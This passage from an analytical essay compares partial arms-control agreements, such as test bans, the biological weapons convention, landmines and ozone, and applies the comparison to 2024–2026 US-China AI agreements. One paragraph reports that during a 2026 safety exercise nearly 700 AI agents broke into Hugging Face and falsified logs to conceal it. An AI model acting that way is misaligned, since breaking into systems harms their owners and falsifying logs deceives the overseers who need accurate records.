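The evidence on nuclear testing itself fits the safety-valve view much better. In 1965 the agency told the Principals that three inspections a year would now give as much assurance as the seven Washington had demanded in 1963. Khrushchev had once offered three, but Moscow had withdrawn the offer, and nobody found out whether his successors would renew it. The agency also suggested banning underground tests above a certain size, and the Principals hardly disputed that the United States could verify this without inspectors. McNamara supported the ban. The Joint Chiefs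 opposed it because the Soviet Union led in large weapons and might catch up in small ones, and because work on missile defence might need big tests. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted any comprehensive ban to allow Plowshare, which it said was making progress.

The Chiefs had disliked a comprehensive ban before 1963, so the treaty did not create their opposition. But Kennedy had then been able to argue with them about detection. After two years of Safeguard A, they and the commission had a working programme to defend, and better detection instruments were no longer enough to overcome their objections. The Principals could not agree on any of the proposals and authorised Foster only to tell the Geneva conference about a large new array of seismometers that the United States was building to detect underground tests.

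## What other partial agreements show

The Cold War happened only once, so nobody can tell from the test bans alone how much of the 33-year wait for a complete ban the 1963 partial ban caused. Other partial agreements allow a rough comparison. Governments followed each of the four below with a deeper agreement on the same subject, in two cases within three years and in the others only after two decades.

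### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974

The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that both governments wanted the 150-kiloton limit on underground weapon tests largely to strengthen détente. They decided to have a text ready for Nixon's visit in summer 1974, and the negotiators left the limit blank for the two leaders to fill in.

In June 1974 the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission had already said they wanted any treaty to leave room for modernising American nuclear forces and certifying the weapons already deployed (DoD and AEC 1974). A limit of 150 kilotons allowed both. It ruled out the larger tests that both countries had carried out many times in the previous decade, but it took effect only on 31 March 1976, and the United States used the interval for a series of big explosions. American supporters of a complete ban objected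 that such a high limit would make further testing look respectable. Feld published his attack on "piecemeal" arms limitation the following year.

On paper, the follow-on duty was stronger than that of 1963, which was only in a preamble. Article I, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, obliges both parties to keep their tests "to a minimum" and to continue negotiating towards an end to all underground weapon tests. Another article called for an agreement on peaceful nuclear explosions. Talks on that agreement opened in Moscow in October 1974 and, after six sessions over 18 months, produced a treaty with the same 150-kiloton limit, according to the Aerospace Corporation. The treaty also provided for observers at some explosions. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper, notes that the Soviet Union had never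 before permitted this on its soil. One partial agreement had led to another, and to a concession on inspection that Khrushchev had refused.

The complete ban took 22 years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating one in 1977, and Moscow agreed to accept foreign-designed seismic stations on its territory. The talks lapsed in 1980, and in 1982 Reagan decided not to resume them. His government wanted to improve verification of the 1974 limit first, then ratify it, and only later discuss further restrictions. A government reluctant to accept a complete ban could thus insist on finishing work on the partial treaty first. Of the four cases, this one best supports the safety-valve view, although a government that disliked a complete ban would probably have found another reason to wait.

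Multilateral test ban negotiations began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Congress had suspended American tests. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the five nuclear powers were settling the important terms among themselves by 1996, and the preamble was one of the few parts that other states still hoped to influence. Arundhati Ghose, the negotiator for India, which did not sign the treaty, wanted the preamble to link the end of testing to nuclear disarmament.

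### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

Diplomats had long treated biological and chemical weapons together, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of both. According to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, a British proposal to separate them and start with biological weapons helped break a long deadlock. The resulting convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons and toxins, but it left chemical weapons legal to make and keep.

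The official American history, the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, explains why Washington did not want a ban on biological weapons to wait for one on chemical weapons. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and many states kept stocks to deter or answer an attack. They would not give these up without reliable assurance that everyone else had done the same. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, so the convention required little that the United States was not already doing.

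The Soviet representative warned in 1969 that a separate biological convention might intensify the chemical arms race. The Soviet Union accepted a separate convention in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. France abstained when the General Assembly approved the text, partly because it feared that the convention would weaken the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons. China called the convention a "sham" for leaving out chemical weapons. But the British minister Joseph Godber told MPs in April 1971 that progress on biological weapons gave him hope of moving on to chemical weapons, as Hansard's *Treaty on Chemical and Biological Warfare* records.

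The Biological Weapons Convention's commitment to further negotiations was about as firm as such clauses get. In Article IX each party undertakes to continue negotiations "in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on a chemical weapons ban. Article XII provided for a conference five years after the convention took effect, which would also review progress on chemical weapons. Even so, newspaper headlines listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* show that within nine days of the signing Britain had joined the United States in opposing a chemical weapons ban proposed by the Soviet Union. Three days later a Soviet official was accusing both of stalling.

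The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the biological one. The main difficulty was inspection. A factory that makes pesticides can make nerve agents, so a ban meant letting foreign inspectors into chemical plants and military sites at short notice, which Moscow resisted until 1987. During the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and the Kurdish town of Halabja, which reminded governments what the weapons did. The end of the Cold War then removed the main reason for keeping large stocks. The promise in Article IX survived in the preamble of the 1993 convention, but it is hard to argue that it shortened the wait. The Soviet warning was not obviously right either, since the United States made no new chemical weapons between 1969 and 1987, when it resumed production with the talks still under way.

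The ban on biological weapons has never been followed by a stronger agreement. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme after signing. Mathews, who advised Australia's delegations from 1984, writes in *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group* that several states regretted gaps in the text as soon as the negotiations closed in September 1971. The parties agreed on voluntary exchanges of data in 1986 and set up a group to draft binding measures in 1994, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Treating biological weapons separately, as the easier problem, produced a treaty sooner but also let states leave their verification unsolved.

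### The landmine protocol, 1996

In May 1996 governments meeting in Geneva tightened the rules on landmines in a protocol to the convention on conventional weapons. Anti-personnel mines had to be detectable. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves after a time, and armies had to mark and guard the areas where they laid longer-lasting ones. States could put off some of these rules for nine years, and they could still make, stockpile and lay anti-personnel mines.

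The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities founded in 1992, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had both asked for a complete ban. They called the protocol far too weak and warned that it might encourage governments to buy a new generation of self-destructing mines. This is the safety-valve worry that competition will move into what a treaty allows. The protocol required its parties to meet regularly but not to negotiate a ban.

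Nineteen months later, in December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The Geneva conference had worked by consensus, so any military power could block a ban. As it ended, Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to meet separately. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return and sign a treaty by the end of the following year. They drafted it outside the Geneva conference and without its consensus rule.

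Getting the landmine ban meant accepting fewer members. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, notes that Iran, Iraq, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all refused to take part, while the United States demanded changes that many others thought would dilute the text, and in the end did not sign. The ban was still worthwhile for those who joined, because they included many of the most heavily mined countries. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which surveys arms control from antiquity onwards, concludes that the ban probably also made the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions possible. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, because their neighbour Russia had never joined and was fighting in Ukraine.

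### The Vienna Convention, 1985

The ozone layer shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and by the 1970s some scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying it. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to research, monitoring and exchanges of information, but set no limit on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted a protocol restricting CFCs in spray cans, but the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its own producers little.

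Along with the convention, the disappointed governments got a resolution asking the United Nations Environment Programme to reopen negotiations on CFCs and, if possible, to hold a conference in 1987 to adopt a protocol. Two months after the signing, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

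Downs attributes American leadership on the protocol largely to industry. He writes that the big American producers had responded quickly to the evidence by developing substitutes, so firms such as DuPont had reason to lobby for limits. But the order of events is less clear, because DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and stepped it up again when limits began to look likely. The prospect of a treaty may therefore have helped to create the substitutes that made compliance inexpensive.

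The protocol's depth is also open to dispute. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) observes that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification, and cites an economic analysis which found that the protocol put into law what polluters were already prepared to do. That fits the first step better than the later ones. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The protocol already required them to reassess the controls at least every four years, and let them tighten cuts on listed chemicals by vote, without every country having to ratify again.

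### What went with speed

| | Threshold Test Ban | Biological Weapons Convention | Landmine protocol | Vienna Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed or adopted | 1974 | 1972 | 1996 | 1985 |
| Left free | Tests up to 150 kilotons | Chemical weapons | Making, keeping and laying most mines | All production of CFCs |
| Deeper agreement | 1996 | 1993 | 1997 | 1987 |
| Time between | 22 years | 21 years | 19 months | 30 months |
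| Follow-on duty | In Article I, undated | In Article IX, undated | None towards a ban | Resolution with a target of 1987 |
| Scheduled reviews | None | After five years | Regular meetings | Regular meetings |
| Harm still visible | Little | Little until the 1980s | Yes | Yes, and growing |
| Dissatisfied campaign | Weak | Weak | Strong | Several governments and environmental groups |
| Cheap substitute | No | Other weapons, at a cost | Other weapons, for most armies | In prospect |

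A duty to negotiate a follow-on agreement is the easiest feature to write into a treaty, but it was the least associated with speed. The two firmest duties preceded the two longest waits, and the landmine ban came fastest, without any such duty. A date and a place to meet seem to matter more than the wording of the duty. But governments tend to accept a near date when they already expect to keep it, so the 1987 target may have reflected their willingness more than it created any. An undated duty kept a subject on the agenda and gave later negotiators a promise to cite.

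Reviews helped when the parties could act on them. The review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention could only urge the chemical weapons negotiators to hurry. The parties to the ozone protocol received new science at each assessment and could tighten the limits right away.

In both quick cases, the harm was still visible and campaigners were dissatisfied, unlike in 1963. The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended the fallout that had frightened parents. After the landmine protocol, people lost their feet to mines much as before, and after the Vienna Convention, CFCs kept rising into the atmosphere. In terms of Levy's voting model, these two partial agreements were worth so little to moderates that a deeper one still only had to beat the status quo. This implies that a better landmine protocol might have delayed the ban. Campaigners' behaviour also mattered. They denounced the landmine protocol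 as a failure from the first day, while much of the American peace movement celebrated the 1963 treaty.

In the two slow cases, some of the missing conditions appeared only shortly before the deeper agreement. Gas attacks made chemical weapons frightening again in the 1980s. The 1993 programme for maintaining warheads without explosions gave the American laboratories a substitute for underground tests. Such changes within a case are better evidence than the comparison between cases, because the country, the weapon and much of the history stay the same.

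The quick cases also differed from the slow ones in who had to agree. Canada could go ahead without Russia, China or the United States, but a test ban without them would have been pointless. The largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals was pressing for limits. Military value also matters. CNAS considers it the most important influence on whether states want to control a weapon at all, and in 1974 neither superpower thought it could do without new warheads.

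Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. If five features had nothing to do with speed, and each were present or absent in each case by coin toss, there would still be about a 28% chance that at least one appeared in both quick cases and neither slow one. Both slow cases also ended only after the Cold War did, which may explain the delays better than anything in the treaties.

The choice of cases also favors the stepping-stone view, because all four partial agreements had a successor and many others have none. In 1977 governments signed a treaty not to use changes to the environment as a weapon of war. They have never amended or extended it, even though new techniques for altering the environment have appeared since.

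### Studies of many agreements

Research on larger numbers of treaties avoids some of these problems. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that governments, which mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, may do so because they choose treaties that require little. Other scholars had concluded from this compliance that threats were unnecessary. Downs and colleagues compare that reasoning to judging an orchestra by counting its mistakes, when a badly rehearsed orchestra may have chosen easier music.

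In one model, two countries each charge a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each country therefore threatens to suspend the treaty if the other cheats. A threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

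Good compliance with a shallow first agreement gives little reason for the confidence Kennedy hoped such an agreement would build. It shows only that neither side found the agreement worth breaking, not how they would behave under one that gave them more to gain by cheating. American compliance with the 1963 test ban, for example, was poor evidence of how the United States would treat a complete ban.

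Downs and colleagues find few deep agreements among American arms agreements since 1945. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of weapons rise by 50% to 70%. They concede that the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic reductions went much further without strong provisions for enforcement, but suspect that the cuts owed more to the collapse of the Soviet system than to the treaties. That explanation fits the reductions of 1991 better than the missile treaty of 1987, which Gorbachev signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

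Their evidence that agreements can deepen comes mainly from trade and European integration, where enforcement grew along with the commitments. They also describe a treaty that from 1954 limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Ships kept discharging three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments instead required separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see in port, and let port authorities detain ships that lacked them. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The weak agreement did deepen, but only after 24 years, and after its parties switched to regulating something they could check.

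Downs later tested the stepping-stone idea more directly. Some scholars recommend starting with an agreement that nearly every state can join, with soft obligations, decisions by near-unanimity and no coercion, expecting that its members will learn to want more. Among fifty environmental agreements, Downs found fourteen that had started this way and seven that had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. Nearly a third of the fourteen appeared to have achieved nothing. The typical strict agreement was 53% deeper on his scale, and the seven grew in membership by an average of 308%. On these figures, small strict agreements added members more reliably than large soft ones strengthened their commitments.

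He acknowledged that his scale was crude, and governments that accept strict enforcement at the start are probably the keenest to solve the problem. He also warned against applying the result to every subject. In security, an agreement that leaves out the reluctant states may achieve almost nothing. In 1963, a strict test ban among America's allies would not have stopped a single Soviet explosion, so the two superpowers could not start with a small group of willing states.

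The largest of these studies, *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023), covers 371 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. By the end of 2015, the parties had formally changed only 38% of them by amendment or protocol. In the main analysis, deeper treaties changed more often than shallow ones, the opposite of what one would expect if shallow treaties naturally grew. Depth made no clear difference for protocols alone, which are the usual way of adding commitments to a loose convention. An amendment need not make a treaty stricter, so these figures are a better measure of how often treaties change than of whether they deepen.

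Two of their other findings match the four cases. Treaties that set up a regular meeting of governments gained protocols at more than three times the rate of other treaties, though in the combined analysis of protocols and amendments this effect appeared only after the researchers removed outliers. Treaties that many signatories had failed to ratify also changed more often, apparently because the others had to win the holdouts over. China and India at first stayed out of the ozone protocol because it offered poorer countries no money or technology, and the 1990 fund helped bring them in.

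New members can have the same effect. The whaling convention of 1946 began as an agreement among whaling nations that wanted to maintain the stocks they hunted. By 1982 it had 37 members, many of which had never hunted whales, and they voted to set the commercial catch at zero.

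## The incremental AI agreements and the case that they lead further

Since 2024 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have reached several small agreements on artificial intelligence, none of which is a treaty. Most appear in the summaries each government published after a summit, and the public knows of one only from a television interview.

### What the two governments have agreed

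| Date | Agreement | Form | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Humans keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Separate accounts of a Biden-Xi meeting | One use of AI |
| May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | Chinese announcement after a Trump-Xi meeting | Nothing |
| 25 September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate lists of summit results | Nothing |
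| 19 November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Interview with the US treasury secretary | One use of AI |
| 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters | Unknown |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first of these agreements in Lima, on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Neither government defined human control or proposed a way to check it. The United States, Britain and France had already announced the same policy in 2022, so the agreement required no change from Washington and was valuable because China joined.

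The United States and China have started wider talks on AI more than once. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing put its foreign ministry's North America department in charge and seemed to value the talks mainly as a way to steady U.S.-China relations. The White House and the State Department led for Washington and concentrated on national security. Biden's term ended without a second session. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Negotiators held the first session in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

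The agreement of 25 September came at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments also agreed to a bilateral communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. Beijing would say only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The different names matter less than the shared promise to exchange views, which is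 weaker than the promise to keep negotiating in the preamble of the 1963 test ban.

The incident channel is so far mostly a plan. A week after the summit, Washington was still preparing to propose a notification system, as Brown reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, an investor, Stephen Wu, raised the same questions in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asking whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Reports from the Shenzhen summit a few days later do not cover these details. By contrast, the hotline memorandum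 of 1963 settled the practical details, and the line opened that summer.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had handled the September negotiations on the channel. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to alert each other to serious incidents. He made no commitment to restrict the technology's development, according to *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, a report in the American Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

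Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks. Neither this account nor the American ones mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

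Bessent gave the most specific details in an interview on the same day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes at length. He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover an air defence battery choosing which incoming missile to shoot at, but the second probably would not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, so there is no text to show which rule the leaders meant.

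The two agreements on human control are partial agreements in the strict sense, but the dialogue and the incident channel, like the hotline, impose no limits. No agreement between the two governments restricts how capable an AI model companies may build.

### Reporting incidents at home first

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, makes the most concrete argument that the channel will lead further. He told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that before either government could use the channel, it would need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably also need technical staff to run the channel, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes.

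Triolo's account of what the channel requires also explains how a small agreement could produce larger ones. A government can't warn a rival about an accident it has not heard of. To keep even a modest promise, it has to build an office that receives reports, employs people who understand them and has legal power over the companies. Any agreement that limited AI development would need the same office. On this view, the channel helps produce larger agreements through the domestic institutions it requires, whether or not Washington and Beijing come to trust each other.

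A recent incident shows why incremental AI agreements are needed. From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. According to its August technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week after the attack ended. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue more generally in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can design rules, and that a decision to release a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

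It is less certain that the channel will produce the reporting rules. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. Since November 2025, China's internet regulator has required companies to report serious network security incidents within hours. Both governments acted for domestic reasons before the channel existed. The channel could still matter by leading to national rules with shorter deadlines. A warning that arrives after 15 days is of little use, and the accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. A reporting rule in either country would be evidence of the channel's influence if it adopted the channel's threshold or if officials justified it by the need to warn the other side.

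The threshold will be hard to agree on. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly hear of anything involving nuclear command systems. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

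A low threshold is better for building towards something larger, because staff at each end would exchange messages regularly instead of waiting years for a disaster. Routine notices were the daily work of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres of 1987. But each AI notice would also reveal something about what a company's models can do and how they fail. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, provided the two sides protect sensitive information.

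### What a warning is worth

Researchers on both sides describe a similar danger. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, warns that a government could easily misread a cyber incident caused by AI as deliberate escalation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no attack was under way if its AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. He calls a hotline "a step in the right direction".

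A hotline alone would help only somewhat, because an attacker can also claim to have had an accident. Suppose a government finds foreign AI agents in its power grid and thinks accident and attack equally likely. Its rival then calls to report an accident. To use invented numbers, suppose the rival would make this call after 90% of real accidents and, as a cover story, after 30% of attacks. The call would then raise the chance that it was an accident from 50% to 75%. If the rival also had to send the company's original incident report, and could fake one in time in only 10% of attacks, the chance would rise to 90%. If attackers called as often as honest governments did, the call alone would leave the chance at 50%.

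This makes the domestic reporting system more valuable than the line. It also gives each government a reason to want the other's system to be good, which is a better foundation for further agreements than goodwill. But an intelligence service could also forge reports, and forgery would become more worthwhile as a government relied on them more.

### A habit of talking

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit that works on crisis communications, makes a different argument for starting small. On the day the Washington summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urged the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Joseph Nye made a similar claim about Cold War agreements.

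Relations between the American and Chinese militaries are a fair test, and the habit did not hold. Beijing suspended the hotline between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The governments agreed in November 2023 to restore the hotline but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*. Beijing treated contact as a favour it could withdraw to show displeasure, so the hotline was least available during crises, when it was most needed.

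Regular meetings did somewhat better. The two militaries have discussed safety at sea and in the air under a 1998 agreement. China suspended those meetings in August 2022 as well, but they resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, as UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports. The agreement survived this long 20-month gap, and the officials had rules and an agenda to return to.

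A US-Chinese military working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, is less encouraging. UA.News calls this its first meeting, but the Chinese defence ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), calls it the fourth. The Chinese count is more plausible, since the two militaries held such a meeting by video in October 2020. In September 2026 they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so six years of occasional meetings had not produced one. The group may have achieved other things in private, but the public record shows mainly further meetings.

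The AI dialogue could be sturdier if technical staff ran it, as Triolo suggests. Specialists with a defined task can keep working when ministers are not speaking. The dialogue now depends on senior officials who are also negotiating over tariffs and chips.

### Partly successful agreements

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), give the broadest historical case for limited AI agreements. They argue that most arms control agreements fall somewhere between success and failure, and that even partly successful ones can make war less likely or less cruel. They also call arms control "path dependent", because governments often build on earlier restrictions on related weapons. For example, the old prohibitions on poison helped lead to the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Their other examples are the successive US-Soviet agreements and the landmine and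 cluster munition treaties.

These examples show only that one step followed another, the same weakness as in the claim that the 1963 test ban led to SALT. They also don't independently support CNAS's earlier judgement about cluster munitions, because Scharre and Lamberth wrote that survey too. But their analysis of why agreements hold is useful for judging the AI agreements.

They find that legal status has little effect on whether states comply. States broke the treaty against poison gas in the First World War, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons for years without a formal agreement on them. States comply mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind. If this is right, it matters little that the agreement on human control exists only in Bessent's interview. It matters more whether each side could tell that the other had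 broken it, and the agreement looks weak on this point because it is almost impossible to see from outside whether a person approved a strike or a program launched it by itself.

Agreements also need to be clear. Complete bans have held better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, because simple rules help enemies coordinate. "No AI decision to use a nuclear weapon" is fairly simple, but "human involvement in major military operations" leaves each side to decide what is major and what counts as involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. The agreement would then have little effect, even if a person still approved every strike.

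Lamberth and Scharre also give reasons for acting early. States give up weapons more easily before their armed forces depend on them, as with blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in orbit. The American laboratories' growing stake in underground testing after 1963 fits this pattern. An agreement on human control may be easier to reach and keep if it is made before armies reorganise around autonomous systems.

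One of their cases directly supports the incident channel. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. When an accident can end mutual restraint, the two sides need a way to explain accidents to each other, though Churchill might not have believed an explanation from Berlin.

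### A framework convention with later protocols

Some proposals would make the step-by-step approach explicit. Under a framework convention, governments first agree on aims, principles and regular meetings, and then negotiate protocols with specific limits. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985 and its Montreal Protocol, which protect the ozone layer. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), a paper by Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and colleagues for a Canadian research institute, proposes such a treaty for AI.

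The design suits a technology that changes quickly. Lamberth and Scharre describe how the treaty of 1899 banned gas only when projectiles released it. When Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, it could therefore claim to have kept to the letter of the treaty. Negotiators who must fix every detail at the start will make similar mistakes about AI. If the parties reassessed protocols every few years and could tighten them by vote, as countries do for ozone, they could correct errors without a new treaty.

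The evidence on whether framework conventions deepen is mixed. Among the environmental treaties that Laurens and colleagues studied, those with regular meetings of governments tended to have more protocols. But the 1992 climate convention used the same design as the ozone convention, and its first protocol, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, required cuts only from industrial countries and was never ratified by the United States. The cost of the cuts and the number of countries that had to make them probably explain the difference better than the design does. Limits on AI would be closer to climate cuts in cost, though a few countries could agree on them.

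The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States signed on the first day, but China has not joined. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt national security, so it doesn't cover the dangers the incident channel is meant to address.

Beijing says it wants wider rules. In September a foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for governing AI worldwide and asked for the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A month later the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development,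 governance* (2026) reports. The stepping-stone view is therefore official Chinese policy, but Beijing risks little by proposing rules that Trump, who rejects global regulation of AI, will not accept. In November Washington signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. Asked about it, Beijing warned against closed and exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). A framework convention would have to reconcile these two approaches, and a small group that left out China could not do for AI what the Ottawa group did for landmines.

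### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that much more will follow. He said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop where it is. McGuire still thought that the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. He and Triolo therefore agree about its immediate value but differ over its prospects.

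Chan adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. That confidence also makes limits unattractive. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" on the day he announced joint guardrails. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the article, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its advantage. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

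Sisson is more hopeful. She expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. The record since May partly supports her. In six months the two governments went from an agreement to talk, to a channel, to a rule about military decisions. But as the commitments have become more ambitious, it has become harder to establish exactly what was agreed. Both governments published the September agreement, whereas the rule on military decisions and the joint guardrails are known from what two American officials told journalists. A written text of either, or a published threshold for the incident channel, would be much better evidence that McGuire is wrong.

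Trade may decide the matter sooner. The AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, and the tariff truce, extended in September, expires in January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they fail to renew the truce, China may well suspend the AI talks, as it suspended military talks in 2022.

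## The case that AI agreements relieve pressure, and how far the nuclear comparison holds

### Calls for a slowdown and the White House accord

The argument that the AI agreements are safety valves starts with their timing. In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" added to calls for slower AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment.

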